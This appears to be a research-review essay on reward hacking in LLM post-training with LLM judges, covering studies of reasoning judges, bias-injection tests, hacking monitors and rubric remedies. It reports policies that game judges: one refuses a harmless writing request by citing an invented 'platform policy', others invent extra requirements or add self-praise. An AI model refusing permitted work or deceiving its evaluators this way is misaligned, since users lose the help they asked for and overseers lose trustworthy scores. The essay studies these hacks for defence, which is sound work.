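If weak judges are easy to exploit, a judge that reasons before scoring might be safer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) tested this. Its gold standard was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, some scoring immediately and others reasoning first, then used the judges to train three small policies.

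Policies learned to exploit every judge that didn't reason. Most eventually got the maximum score from their training judge, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the exploitation. Giving the judge rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B didn't prevent it, and neither did penalising the policy for moving too far from its starting point.

Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters appeared to do much better. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. One policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard, as judged by GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, won 85.2%.

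The researchers then read roughly 100 of the Llama model's answers. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The model refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbade it to write text. It added a line suggesting that the answer had ended, then praised its refusal and quoted an invented policy that banned exactly this request. GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented policy as real and scored the answer 9. All the answers the researchers read used the same strategy.

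Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, learned instead to make up extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and mark the other answer down for missing them. The policy won 90.8% of comparisons on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3.

The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how good the policies were. The judges' accuracy didn't predict the outcome either. A 14-billion-weight judge that used rubrics but didn't reason agreed with the gold standard about as well as the 8-billion-weight reasoning judge did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897 and 0.893). Yet the gold-standard score fell for a policy that exploited the non-reasoning judge and rose for one that exploited the reasoning judge.

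The difference probably arises because the successful reasoning judges learned from the written reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, the gold-standard judge, as well as from its scores. Policies exploited reasoning judges trained without that written reasoning in the usual way, and the policies' gold scores fell. A judge that has learned to reason like the gold standard may also make the same mistakes, so a policy that exploits the judge could get high scores from the gold standard too.

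This is consistent with Aggarwal and colleagues' finding that reasoning judges produced better models, because their tests included mathematics and physics, where an invented policy can't produce the right answer. The tricks fooled models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But GPT-OSS-120B still missed the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn about it, while a person would have spotted the problem immediately after reading a few of the answers.

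### Which biases a policy finds first

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that adds one known bias to each run:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

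The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature, such as self-praise, in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and on instructions with explicit requirements. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
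| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Policies generally took longer to find features that were more common in bad answers, perhaps because training on the ordinary score was also discouraging them. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a short test may miss some biases, such as self-praise, which a developer would have missed by checking only the first 400 steps.

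After one policy learned to praise its own answers, its HealthBench score fell to 36.1%, from 42.8% before training. Training without the added bias raised the score to 47.4%.

The researchers also built an AI agent that looks for hacking by comparing answers from different stages of training. The agent sees the combined reward but not the bonus. With the better of two underlying models, it found the start of hacking in all six runs, and its estimates missed the reference ranges by a total of only 11 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three runs. A blessing at the end of one fluent answer looks harmless, so this hack is easy to miss without noticing that every answer now has one.

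### Making rubrics harder to exploit

One simple remedy is to vary the criteria that are rewarded at each training step. *Rubric Dropout* leaves a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward, and changes the selection at each step. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A policy that has learned an easy way to satisfy "is well organised" is then not rewarded for it every time.

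The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score answers on other benchmarks. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Medical peak | Medical late average | Science peak | Science late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

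Dropout mostly slows the decline. In science, the policy still lost 16.4 points between its peak and the end of training, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping at the peak would have worked much better than training to the end with or without dropout, but a developer has to know when the peak has come. Scoring answers with Claude could identify the peak, at about 20 times GPT-4o-mini's price per token. Dropping 60% of the criteria worked slightly worse than dropping none, and giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most worked even worse.

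Dropout can make training favour a dangerous reply when it removes an essential criterion. If a step ignores the head-injury rubric's criterion on emergency care, the thorough reply that never mentions emergency care scores 1.9/1.9 = 1, while "Take him to the emergency department now" scores 0.9/1.9 = 0.47. Other steps favour the safer reply, but a developer could sensibly exempt essential criteria from dropout.

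Overlapping criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria all cover danger signs and each is independently dropped half the time, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit consistently gave higher gold scores than dropping criteria independently.

Developers can also look for a rubric's gaps before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write a bad answer that gets full marks. A second model confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, and another revises the rubric to catch the flaw. In one example, a rubric asks only for the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but puts it in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. This method resembles *Rubricon*'s search for gaps, except that the first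 model deliberately tries to write a bad answer.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired ones and 74.0% for rubrics made with the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing actual bad answers. The number of criteria barely changed, so the gain didn't come from longer rubrics.

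Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that adjusted for length or style. This is encouraging but indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the main experiments didn't track whether the training score and true quality diverged. An attacker that makes a few attempts per rubric may also miss tricks that a policy finds after a thousand steps of training.

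Updating the criteria during training addresses this problem more directly, since the new criteria are based on what the policy is writing at the time. Online elicitation, which beat fixed rubrics in Rezaei and colleagues' tests, works this way. If answers start to include self-praise, the method can add a criterion that subtracts marks for it. The penalty matters because, as with unnecessary disclaimers, the policy may keep praising itself even after this stops earning marks.

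The judge must also be able to apply the new criterion. GPT-OSS-120B had explicit warnings about invented policies but still gave such policies high scores, so adding a criterion against them would probably have changed little unless a different judge or a person checked it.
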